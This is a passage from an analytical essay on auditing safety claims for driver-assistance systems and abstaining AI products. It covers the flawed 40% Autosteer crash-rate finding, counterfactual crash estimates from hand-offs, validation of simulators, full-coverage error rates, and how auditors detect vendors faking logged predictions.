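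The matches show that police reports and news stories can omit that a driver was using driver assistance, so an auditor cannot rely on them to find crashes that involved it. The matches do not show that the system caused any of the nine crashes. "Engaged" in these reports can mean that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Electrek also has to guess which system the driver was using, for example by assuming that a car turning at an intersection was using Full Self-Driving. The outlet is campaigning against the redactions and looks for fatal crashes that are easy to identify, so the nine are not a representative sample.

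Most of these matches also cannot reveal missing reports, because they depend on a report that Tesla did file. To find unreported crashes, an auditor has to start from another source, such as news coverage, and check whether each crash appears in the federal data. Electrek found a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, this way and noted that it was missing from the federal data. The crash appeared in the next release, so the report had only been late in reaching the public.

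Redaction can also hide facts that favor the vendor. In May 2026, Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported for its automated driving system. Electrek concluded that the system was not at fault in most of them, though it found some of the incidents concerning.

### The 40% fall credited to Autosteer

In one well-known case, the missing data were miles, and the regulator itself made the mistake. In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Williston, Florida. NHTSA investigated and reported in January 2017 that the rate of Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed had dropped "by almost 40 percent" after Autosteer, Autopilot's automatic steering, was installed. Elon Musk quoted the finding on Twitter the same day, and Bloomberg wrote that Autopilot had been vindicated.

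NHTSA had not published the crash and mileage figures. Quality Control Systems Corp., a research firm in Maryland, requested them in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued that June. NHTSA then refused the request, saying disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". It released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request, after a court opinion went against it.

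*NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) reanalyzed NHTSA's data. NHTSA had counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. By those counts, the rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles.

The problem was in the mileage data. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla apparently supplied the last odometer reading before the installation and the next one after it. For most of the cars, the two readings differed or at least one was missing.

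| Odometer readings around the installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, so the mileage is known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Different, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Both missing | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
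| Other cases | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |

In the third and fourth rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer, about a fifth of all the crashes in the "before" group, but no miles. NHTSA seems to have assumed that the cars in the fourth row came with Autosteer installed, although three of them had crashed before they had it. The cars in the third row must have driven some distance before their first reading, but NHTSA treated that distance as zero. Both choices made the crash rate before Autosteer too high.

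For the cars in the second row, NHTSA left out all the miles between the two readings. These total about 59 million, 2.6 times the miles it counted for those cars before Autosteer was installed. The missing miles were also concentrated in the cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer.

The first two rows are the only large groups with mileage both before and after the installation. Their combined crash rate, as NHTSA counted it, fell by only 11%, and even that figure depends on when the cars drove the missing 59 million miles. The rate fell by 41% if they drove all of those miles after the installation, but rose by 71% if they drove them all before it. If they drove half before and half after, the rate barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.75 crashes per million miles. An auditor who calculated this range would have seen that the data could not support a claim of a 40% fall, or even establish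 whether the rate rose or fell.

For the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Quality Control Systems Corp. emphasized this result but did not vouch for the data. These cars were only 13% of the fleet, and the two rates are based on 32 and 64 crashes, so the 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly 4% to 143% even if the data are accurate. In the firm's statistical model, cars that had been driven further were less likely to have crashed. One would expect the opposite, so even these records may be inaccurate.

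The data would also have left out any car destroyed in a crash before it could receive Autopilot, but could have included cars destroyed afterward. This would make the earlier crash rate too low and exaggerate the increase. Comparing these cars with the same models without Autopilot might have helped, but NHTSA had not asked Tesla for data on those. Tesla had also added automatic emergency braking and other safety features before Autosteer, so part of any improvement could have come from those features.

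The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence for a 40% fall in the crash rate, but it doesn't prove that Autosteer caused crashes. By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". That year the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group funded by insurers, found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

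Simple checks would have revealed much of the problem in NHTSA's spreadsheet. It had crashes without any miles, and 11 cars with negative mileage because NHTSA had subtracted a reading from an empty cell. Two tables in the same file gave different totals. An auditor can run the same checks on a vendor's data, and test whether each car's assisted and manual miles add up to the change in its odometer. The auditor can also check the odometer figures against outside readings from repair shops, inspections and resale records.

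### Easier miles

One strength of NHTSA's analysis was that it included all miles driven after the installation, whether or not the driver was using Autosteer. Most published figures compare assisted miles with manual ones, which tend to be harder because drivers choose when to take over. This bias adds to any mismatch in vehicle age or crash severity.

Suppose a system and its drivers are equally safe. Each has 0.5 crashes per million miles on easy stretches and 3 per million on hard ones. The drivers use the system for most of the easy miles but take over for most of the hard ones.

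| | Easy miles (millions) | Hard miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 60 | 5 | 45 | 0.69 |
| Manual | 20 | 15 | 55 | 1.57 |

The system looks 2.3 times safer even though it makes no difference. To correct this, an auditor calculates each group's crash rate separately for easy and hard miles, then weights the rates by the whole fleet's mix of miles. That mix was 80% easy and 20% hard, so the adjusted rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 for both groups.

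The same method works for drivers. Young and very old drivers crash more often per mile, so if they use the system less than other drivers, the system will look safer than it is. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, made an early published attempt to adjust Autopilot's crash rates for both road type and driver age. The auditor needs to know who was driving, and telemetry may not show this because a car's owner is not always its driver. The groups also quickly become small, since dividing the 45 assisted crashes among two road types and four age groups would leave fewer than six per group on average.

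More recent comparisons, including Tesla's and Waymo's, account for differences between roads better than differences between drivers. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver who could take over on difficult stretches of road, but the company still decides where and when they operate.

Road type is only a rough measure of difficulty, because highway miles can include a construction zone in heavy rain, where drivers may take over. With detailed location data, an auditor can compare assisted and manual driving on the same stretch of road at the same time of day and in the same weather. If almost everyone takes over on a stretch, it has too few assisted miles to compare. The auditor should exclude it from both groups and state that the result does not apply to such places.

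If an auditor counts crashes up to 30 seconds after a hand-off as assisted, the miles driven in those 30 seconds should also count as assisted. This lowers the crash rate very little. At 60 mph, a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds. With one hand-off for every 20 assisted miles, 100 million assisted miles would grow to at most 102.5 million. If the fleet had 137 assisted crashes, its rate would fall from 1.37 to 1.34 per million miles.

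## Estimating what would have happened without the hand-off

A complete list of crashes and miles still leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented. To know how the system would have driven alone, an auditor has to estimate their number.

To estimate what would have happened if the system had been left alone, the auditor needs to know who ended its control. If the driver took over, the auditor estimates what would have happened if the system had kept driving, but if the system gave up control, the question is what would have happened if nobody had responded. In that second case, a Level 2 system may leave the car with no one steering, while some automated driving systems can stop the car by themselves.

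### From 2 to 1,002

Suppose a vendor tests a system for a million miles with drivers ready to take over. The system crashes twice, and all 1,000 hand-offs end safely. Without the hand-offs, the system would have crashed between 2 times, if none of them prevented a crash, and 1,002 times, if all of them did. To narrow this range, the auditor needs evidence about individual hand-offs.

| Evidence | Fewest crashes by the system alone | Most |
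|---|---|---|
| Counts of crashes and hand-offs only | 2 | 1,002 |
| Records show that 700 hand-offs were routine, such as a driver taking over to park | 2 | 302 |
| In another 240, the system was already braking hard enough to avoid a collision | 2 | 62 |
| In simulations of the other 60, 8 end in a crash however other drivers react, and 40 never do | 10 | 22 |

The last 12 hand-offs end in a crash under some assumptions about other drivers and not under others, which is why a range remains.

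Evidence that a hand-off was harmless lowers only the upper figure. Raising the lower figure requires evidence that particular hand-offs prevented crashes, which a vendor has little reason to volunteer.

Suppose the vendor claims that the system alone would crash fewer than five times per million miles. A range of 2 to 62 neither confirms nor rules out that claim, but a range of 10 to 22 contradicts it. Each row also adds an assumption, for example that a system that was braking would have kept braking. The auditor should publish every row so that a reader who distrusts the simulator can use the range of 2 to 62 instead.

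### Waymo's simulated contacts

Waymo published an early model for this kind of estimate in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, all but 65,000 of them with a trained operator behind the wheel. It lists every actual contact with another road user or object, however slight, and every contact that would probably have happened if the operator had not taken over.

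Waymo estimated the second group by simulating each hand-off:

1. Give the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the hand-off, along with the recorded sensor data.
2. Let the software drive for a few seconds, and check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded path with a model of how people try to avoid collisions. The simulated person reacts after a set response time and cannot brake or swerve harder than a human could.
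4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step prevents false crashes. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, so the operator takes over and speeds up again before the driver behind has to brake. If the simulated car slows down while the car behind follows its recorded path, they collide, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

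The paper reports 47 contacts. Twenty happened on the road and 27 only in simulation, so a report of real contacts alone would have left out more than half. For two of the real contacts, the simulation predicted a somewhat worse outcome without the hand-off, so Waymo counted them as simulated and published a split of 18 actual and 29 simulated. Waymo judged none of the 47 likely to cause severe injuries. Of the eight most serious, in which an airbag deployed or probably would have, five were simulated.

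More than 99.9% of the hand-offs led to no simulated contact. Since 29 did lead to contact, there must have been more than 29,000 hand-offs, or at least one every 210 miles on average. An outsider who knew only the number of hand-offs could not have ruled out tens of thousands of contacts.

Waymo ran the simulations with the software that was in the car at the time. It had used the 2019 hand-offs to improve later versions, so simulating those versions on the same events could have been misleading. An auditor should insist that vendors do the same, because they can otherwise fix each recorded failure and then report that the system passes.

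The share of hand-offs that prevented a crash depends on which hand-offs someone studies, so a percentage means little without a description of them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a study of the events leading up to crashes, which concluded that 68% of disengagements came in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. Waymo's figure, which included every routine hand-off, was below 0.1%.

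### How other drivers would have reacted

Waymo's model gave one response to each situation, and a small change in that response can determine whether there is a crash. Suppose two cars are traveling at 45 mph, one second apart, and the first brakes at six-tenths of the acceleration of gravity. A second driver who brakes equally hard will avoid a collision by reacting within a second, but one who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the first car at a closing speed of about 20 mph.

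With a single response time of 0.9 seconds, the simulation would show no contact in any such case. But if 30% of real drivers take longer than a second, ten such hand-offs should count as three crashes. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities this way as an improvement, and say they chose single responses for transparency and simplicity.

Waymo's procedure can also miss collisions. It used the model of human behavior only if the simulated car overlapped with someone's recorded path, so the model could remove contacts but never add them. For example, if the operator slowed for a car that was pulling out, its driver may have cleared the lane quickly in response. The simulation would then show no overlap, because the recorded car is gone before the simulated one arrives. Had the operator not slowed, the other driver might have hesitated in the middle of the lane. An auditor can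 look for such cases by running the model on a sample of hand-offs that showed no overlap.

Some simulated outcomes depend on an assumption about how one person would react. In one simulation, Waymo's car met a vehicle coming the wrong way at night and stopped in its lane. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the vehicle hit the stationary car at 29 mph. If Waymo had assumed that the driver would swerve, the result could have been a near miss instead of one of the eight most serious events.

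The auditor should ask for near misses as well as crashes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) sorts simulated encounters by the lowest value of a time-to-collision measure. Zero is a crash, up to half a second is a near-crash, and up to one second is high risk. If a vendor reports two simulated crashes and 50 near-crashes, slightly slower reactions in the simulation could have produced many more crashes.

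### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system keeps computing and logging its intended path after the human has taken control. Engineers also call this shadow mode or silent testing. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) cites descriptions of Tesla's version from 2019. The auditor compares the path the system planned at the moment of the hand-off with where other road users actually went, and marks any overlap as a possible crash.

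This method needs no simulated sensors, and the vendor's software records its plan before anyone knows how the event will end. But the comparison soon becomes unreliable. If the driver brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, then after two seconds the car is about 32 feet behind where it would have been at constant speed, and 22 mph slower. Any path the system plans at that point starts from the safer position the driver created, so it may look sensible even if the system would have crashed. The auditor can therefore use only the plans from the first moments after the hand-off, and even then other road users may already be reacting to the driver.

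Researchers who develop driving software have the same problem in open-loop evaluation, where they score a planned path against a recording. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) explains that such a test never exposes the software to the consequences of its own actions. In a closed-loop test, the software drives in a simulator, and its actions change what it encounters next.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Across seven driving systems, they found no significant relationship between how closely a system's planned path matched the recorded one and how well it drove in closed loop. The system with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a logged path as safe because it resembles what the human did, or as dangerous because it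 differs.

A score that checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and similar problems did much better. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the systems in the same order. The collision part of the score alone had a correlation of 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored close to 98% or higher on collisions, which left little room to tell them apart. The driving score also penalizes slow driving, so it does not measure safety alone.

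*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that small errors in a planned path may build up into failures once the software has to keep driving from wherever those errors put the car. It recommends treating open-loop scores as indirect evidence and adding a closed-loop test in which other road users react. Shadow logs are a good way to choose which events to simulate in a hand-off audit. They can also expose a poor simulator, because the first simulated second should match the path that the system logged.

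### Reviewing a random sample

An auditor without a simulator can ask experts to review a sample of hand-offs:

1. Get a complete list of hand-offs and draw the sample at random. The vendor must not choose it or replace cases that are awkward to review.
2. Show two reviewers the video and data up to the hand-off, along with the system's logged plan. Hide what the driver did next, because hard braking can make a situation look more dangerous than it was.
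3. Have each reviewer independently choose between "crash", "no crash" and "cannot tell".
4. Calculate the result once with the unclear cases as crashes and once without them, and give the margin of error.

Sampling leaves a large margin of error. If reviewers find that three of 100 sampled hand-offs prevented a crash, the full 1,000 probably include between 6 and 85 such cases. If they find none, there could still be about 30, which is 15 times the number of recorded crashes. The auditor can get a better estimate by reviewing every hand-off that involved hard braking or a close approach and sampling only the rest.

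Missing records can bias even a random sample. If video is unavailable for 10 of the 100, those 10 belong with the unclear cases, since video may be most likely to be missing for the most violent events.

Reviewers may also overestimate danger. Wang and Zhou warn that a falling time-to-collision does not prove that a crash is unavoidable, because the measure does not account for any braking in progress. Reviewers should check whether the system still had room to stop, and whether there is any sign in the log that it would have.

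### Checking the simulator

The vendor usually builds the simulator, and Waymo's models of human behavior are proprietary. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that a simulator can give false confidence by missing failures that would happen on the road, or raise false alarms by showing failures that would not. Different simulators can also give different results for the same driving software, and some give different results on repeated runs of the same test.

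A vendor's statement that its simulator is "validated" proves little by itself. Of the 235 studies in the review, 94% report some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 (26%) report measures from more than one of four areas: sensors, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator whose images look real may still get braking distances wrong. The auditor should ask which parts of the simulation the vendor compared with reality, and whether those parts affect the chance of a crash.

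The most direct check is to replay known crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety* describes how Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. In simulation, the software avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle struck the Waymo vehicle from behind. This result is only as reliable as the simulator. To test the simulator, an auditor should first replay the crashes with the human drivers' recorded actions and check whether they happen at the right place and speed. The auditor should choose the crashes and exclude any from the data that the vendor used to tune its models.

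The simulator must also replay safe drives without generating a collision. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) ran both tests on world models, AI systems that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. Starting half a second before a real collision, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of their continuations, while a new model did so in 86%. On clips without a collision, the rate was 2% for both existing models and 8% for the new one. An auditor who tested only ordinary driving would have preferred the existing models, which missed most of the crashes.

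Even a low false-alarm rate matters when real crashes are rare. Suppose tests on known cases show that a simulator reproduces 80% of crashes and adds a false crash to 2% of safe drives. It then predicts 40 crashes for 1,000 hand-offs. If the same error rates apply to those hand-offs, the auditor can correct the count by subtracting the false crashes expected in 1,000 safe drives and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

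(40 − 0.02 × 1,000) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 26

The answer would be 38 if the false-alarm rate were 1% and 13 if it were 3%. The auditor needs to test many more than 100 safe drives to tell those rates apart reliably.

The simulated road users need their own test, because they can be too careful or too reckless. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a trial run with the default settings of a common model of how drivers follow one another produced no collisions. The default driver keeps such a large gap that it rarely collides. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive across 700 scenarios, and reported the smallest gaps as well as the collisions.

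*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports errors in the other direction. Drivers in real crashes braked harder as the collision approached, but simulated drivers in two of the methods examined mostly kept accelerating, which would tend to make crashes too common or too severe. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) cites a stricter standard, under which simulated traffic must match real traffic in the rate, type and severity of crashes, in near misses, and in speeds, following distances and yielding.

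Finally, the auditor should rerun the vendor's simulations with different settings, such as response times from 0.7 to 2.5 seconds and weaker braking on wet roads. A vendor that will not hand over its simulator can run the cases while the auditor watches. If the number of crashes varies from 3 to 30 across these settings, the auditor should publish that range.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Waymo still relies heavily on simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano) describes tests of how the software responds to conflicts, run on a virtual platform that Waymo calibrated with its own data. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, June 2026) reports on a simulated driver called ReD. According to *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (CleanTechnica, 2025), Waymo also combines several methods before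 it approves a release because it considers no single measure sufficient.

Auditors can largely avoid this problem when cars drive with nobody at the wheel, because they can count real crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives of driverless cars and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The institute limits this result to the driverless cars it studied, so the result does not apply to a test fleet with operators or to a Level 2 system.

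Regulators have begun to set conditions for simulators. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to ensure that virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an amendment to the draft that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

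California requires companies to describe their safety case, which is their argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The California DMV decided that companies must explain how their evidence supports the argument but need not submit all the evidence. The agency may therefore see a company's conclusions from simulation without the simulations themselves, although it can ask for specific information about incidents on public roads.

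### Judging the system with its driver

A vendor of a Level 2 system can object that nobody is supposed to use it without a driver, so customers will only experience the two together. Some functions may also be missing by design. If a system does not respond to traffic lights because the driver is meant to, a simulation without the driver would produce repeated crashes and reveal only a limitation already documented in the manual.

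The objection is sound for a claim about how often customers crash, since that claim need not count prevented crashes. But the combined figure depends on who the drivers are. Waymo selected its operators for good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. They also had nothing to do but watch, so Schwall and colleagues caution against treating their performance as typical.

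Suppose the system in the million-mile test would have crashed 20 times alone, and trained operators prevented 18 of those crashes. If ordinary customers prevented only 70%, the same software would have six crashes instead of two. Now suppose an update cuts the system's own crashes to ten, but the trained operators come to trust it more and prevent only 80%, down from 90%. There would still be two crashes, even though the system alone would crash half as often. An insurer would care about the crashes that still happen with a driver, while a company deciding whether to remove the driver would need the figure for the system alone.

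| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often do customers crash when they use the system? | Real crashes per mile, including those soon after a hand-off |
| How often would the system crash without a driver? | Real crashes under system control plus estimated crashes that drivers prevented, as a range |
| How dependable are the drivers? | Share of those potential crashes that they prevented |
| Is a driverless fleet safer than human drivers? | Real crashes per driverless mile, compared with human drivers in the same places |

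Researchers can directly measure how reliably drivers intervene by making the automation fail. In the driving simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automated car failed to detect a motorcyclist while overtaking, gave no warning, and would hit the motorcyclist unless the participant intervened. Researchers can stage such dangerous failures only in simulation, and people who know they are in a study may pay more attention than they would in everyday driving.

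Wang and Zhou recommend judging takeovers on real roads by how the car moves afterward, including how close it comes to the vehicle ahead and how hard it has to brake. A driver who touches the brake within half a second has responded quickly but may not have braked hard enough. These measurements are a fair test of a vendor's claim that its drivers are a safety feature.

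## Scoring AI products that may decline to answer

An auditor can usually find out what an AI product would have answered more easily than how a car would have driven without a hand-off. The auditor can rerun a diagnostic program on the same scan, which doesn't change when a doctor reads it. The main difficulty is getting the vendor to reveal the withheld answer, which it may not want to do.

### Three rates from 1,000 cases

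Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans, answers 800 and returns "uncertain" for 200. It gets 40 of the 800 wrong, so the vendor advertises an error rate of 5%. Suppose also that it would have misread 80 of the other 200.

- Coverage = cases answered / all cases = 800 / 1,000 = 80%
- Answered-only error rate = wrong answers / cases answered = 40 / 800 = 5%
- Full-coverage error rate = (wrong answers + errors among the withheld answers) / all cases = (40 + 80) / 1,000 = 12%

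The full-coverage error rate is the average of the error rates on answered and declined cases, weighted by each group's share of the cases: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

If the vendor logged nothing, the auditor knows only that answering the 200 declined cases would have added between 0 and 200 errors. The full-coverage error rate is therefore between 4% (40 / 1,000) and 24% (240 / 1,000). The width of this range equals the share of abstentions, so it would be two percentage points for a product that declined 2% of cases.

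The advertised 5% falls inside this range, but it would be the full-coverage rate only if the program would have misread 10 of the 200 scans it declined. In that case, it would do no worse on the scans it declined than on those it answered, and letting it abstain would have little benefit.

### Error at each level of coverage

Most products abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold, which the vendor can change. *Knowing When Not to Answer* describes how to trace the effect: calculate coverage and the answered-only error rate at every threshold, then plot one against the other. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the error rate at fixed coverage levels of 80% and 90%, so that readers can compare systems at the same point. For the 1,000 scans, the curve might run through these points:

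| Lowest confidence at which the program answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Answered-only error rate | Wrong answers as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 12 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 65% | 90% | 70 | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| no minimum | 100% | 120 | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The vendor could lower its advertised error rate from 5% to 2% without improving the program, by having it answer only 60% of questions. If the vendor advertised 5%, a competitor that advertised 3% at 60% coverage would seem to have the better product, even though this program's error rate at that coverage is only 2%.

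An auditor who has the confidence scores for the 800 answered cases can draw the curve up to 80% coverage by raising the threshold. To draw the rest, the auditor needs the withheld predictions.

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes this because one confident mistake can affect the area too much. If the program's most confident answer is wrong, the answered-only error rate is 100% when it answers only that case and still 10% when it answers ten, even if the other nine are right. The paper instead uses wrong answers as a share of all cases, the last column in the table. The area under that curve, AUGRC, depends on the accuracy at full coverage and on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones:

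AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 88% accuracy, AUGRC would be 0.06 if the confidence scores were random and about 0.007 if they ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The program in the table has an AUGRC of about 0.024. AUGRC helps compare products before anyone has picked a threshold, but a hospital that will use only one threshold needs the error rate and coverage at that threshold.

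### Forcing 20 answers

The auditor can narrow the range of 4% to 24% by forcing the program to answer some of the scans it declined. Suppose the auditor picks 20 of the 200 declined scans at random and the program gets 8 wrong. That 40% error rate suggests 80 errors among all 200 and a full-coverage error rate of 12%.

With only 20 forced answers, the 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 16%, and even the low end is well above the advertised 5%. Forcing 100 answers and finding 40 errors would narrow the interval to about 11% to 13%.

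These intervals describe the 1,000 scans in the test. A claim about future patients is less certain, because the 5% error rate also comes from a sample. With 40 errors in 800 answers, the 95% interval for that rate is about 3.7% to 6.7%.

The auditor has to pick the 20 declined scans, because a vendor could choose ones that the program narrowly declined, cases where it is more often right.

### Treating abstentions as missing data

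Choe and colleagues show how an auditor can, under two conditions, estimate the full-coverage rate without seeing any withheld answers. They treat these answers as missing data, like skipped questions in a survey.

First, among cases with the same input, the decision to abstain must be unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. This holds if the test cases are independent of the product's training data, because the product then has no access to the correct answers. A hospital can ensure this by testing with its own patients' scans. The auditor also needs every input the product uses. If a program abstains partly because of a patient's age, for example, the condition could fail when the auditor has only the image.

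Second, the product must have at least a small chance of answering every kind of case. If it always abstains on some inputs, it could be arbitrarily bad at them and the data would look the same.

Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 scans are blurry and that the program answers a random fifth of those:

| | Scans | Answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 750 | 750 | 20 | 2.7% |
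| Blurry | 250 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The program answered one in five blurry scans, so the auditor counts each one it answered as five. The auditor multiplies the 20 errors on blurry scans by five to get 100, adds the 20 errors on clear scans, and estimates 120 errors in 1,000 scans, or 12%. If the program had declined every blurry scan, the auditor could not estimate its error rate on them this way.

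Real inputs differ in far more ways than clear or blurry, so Choe and colleagues fit two statistical models. One predicts the product's score on an input, *m*, from the cases it answered. The other predicts the probability that it abstains, *a*. The estimate is the average of the following over all cases, where *s* is the actual score (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

- if the product abstained: *m*
- if it answered: *m* + (*s* − *m*) / (1 − *a*)

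The second term corrects mistakes in the first model. Suppose that model wrongly predicts 90% accuracy on blurry scans, or 225 correct out of 250. Each of the 30 right answers adds 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and each of the 20 wrong ones subtracts 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The total correction is −75, which lowers the estimate from 225 to the true figure of 150. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust, because it can be accurate when either model is poor, as long as the other is good.

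In a simulation with 2,000 inputs, Choe and colleagues compared two products whose full-coverage accuracies were 86% and 74%. On answered cases alone, they scored 86% and 81%, so abstention hid more than half of the difference. Over 1,000 repetitions, the doubly robust method's 95% intervals missed the true difference the expected 5% of the time. Averaging predicted scores alone missed it 64% or 91% of the time, depending on the type of model. Weighting answered cases alone missed it 14% or 3% of the time, with intervals about twice as wide.

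The method still needs reasonable models. With simple linear models for both parts, the doubly robust intervals missed the true difference every time.

The researchers also ran three comparisons on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 categories. They used the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities.

| Comparison | True difference in full-coverage score | 95% interval |
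|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, two fixed thresholds | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same classifier, two random abstention rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Different classifiers, same random rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

In the first comparison, the stricter threshold raised the answered-only score by 0.06 and cut coverage by 20 points, but the method correctly showed no difference between the underlying classifiers. This result was partly lucky, because fixed thresholds break the second condition. Choe and colleagues explain that the estimate worked because the two versions declined similar images and would have scored similarly on them.

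### When the case goes to a person

Most products use a fixed threshold to decide when to abstain, so later work has looked for methods that do not need random abstention. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, call the assumption of random abstention impractical for systems that pass cases to a human expert. They instead study how much passing a case on improves accuracy.

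If the vendor logged the withheld predictions, the auditor can compare them with the human's answers case by case. Suppose the program declined 200 scans and would have misread 80 of them, while doctors misread 20. Passing the scans to doctors then prevented a net 60 errors.

Without those predictions, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, with the abstention threshold as the cutoff. If the program misreads 20% of the scans it answers just above the threshold, and doctors misread 8% of the scans it declines just below it, the doctors' error rate at the threshold is 12 percentage points lower. This comparison does not cover the scans on which the program was least confident, which often matter most for the full-coverage rate.

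### What a vendor should log

Logged predictions make most of this estimation unnecessary. A regulator or buyer could require the following:

1. For every abstention, log the prediction the product had formed, or state that it had not formed one, for example because the file was unreadable.
2. Log the confidence score and the threshold in force at the time.
3. Log the reason for abstaining, with separate codes for low confidence, an unusual input, poor image quality, a policy refusal and a technical failure.
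4. Keep the input and the exact version of the product, so that someone else can run the case again.
5. Let the auditor choose a random share of abstentions to override, such as 10%.
6. Seal the log before anyone knows the outcomes, by sending the auditor a hash of each day's entries.
7. Record the correct answer for abstentions as carefully as for answered cases, from a source that has not seen the prediction.

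The fifth item resembles a proposal by Choe and colleagues that vendors give evaluators a version of the product that reveals its answer for an agreed share of abstentions. They argue that a version that never abstains would not be enough, because the evaluator also needs to know which cases the product normally declines.

Overriding an abstention in live use is acceptable where a wrong answer does little harm, such as in sorting invoices. For medical scans, the auditor should run the overrides offline, while the doctor reads the scan as usual and never sees the forced answer. This requires only extra computing time.

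Language models need a different procedure because a chatbot that replies "I don't know" may not have produced any other answer. The auditor has to ask again and instruct it to answer. The new instruction can affect more than whether the chatbot answers, so the auditor should publish its wording and check whether it changes the answers to other questions.

### Faked predictions and faked doubt

A vendor that has to log its withheld predictions could fill them in after learning the diagnosis, produce them with a larger model than the one customers use, or leave out the embarrassing ones. Sealing the log prevents late entries. Numbering the cases and checking that every abstention has an entry exposes omissions.

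The auditor can check for a substituted model by rerunning a random sample of abstentions on the archived product after the vendor has sealed the log. Suppose the log has 9 errors in the 180 abstentions outside the sample, but the archived product misreads 8 of the 20 in the sample. If the log came from the archived product, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 audits. The auditor can also compare the 20 reruns with the log entries for the same scans. Some AI products give slightly different answers on each run, so the auditor should first measure how often repeated runs disagree.

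Another sign of faking is a sudden change in the error rate at the threshold for answering. If the program misreads 20% of the scans it only just answers, it should misread a similar share of those it only just declines, so a rate of 2% would be suspicious.

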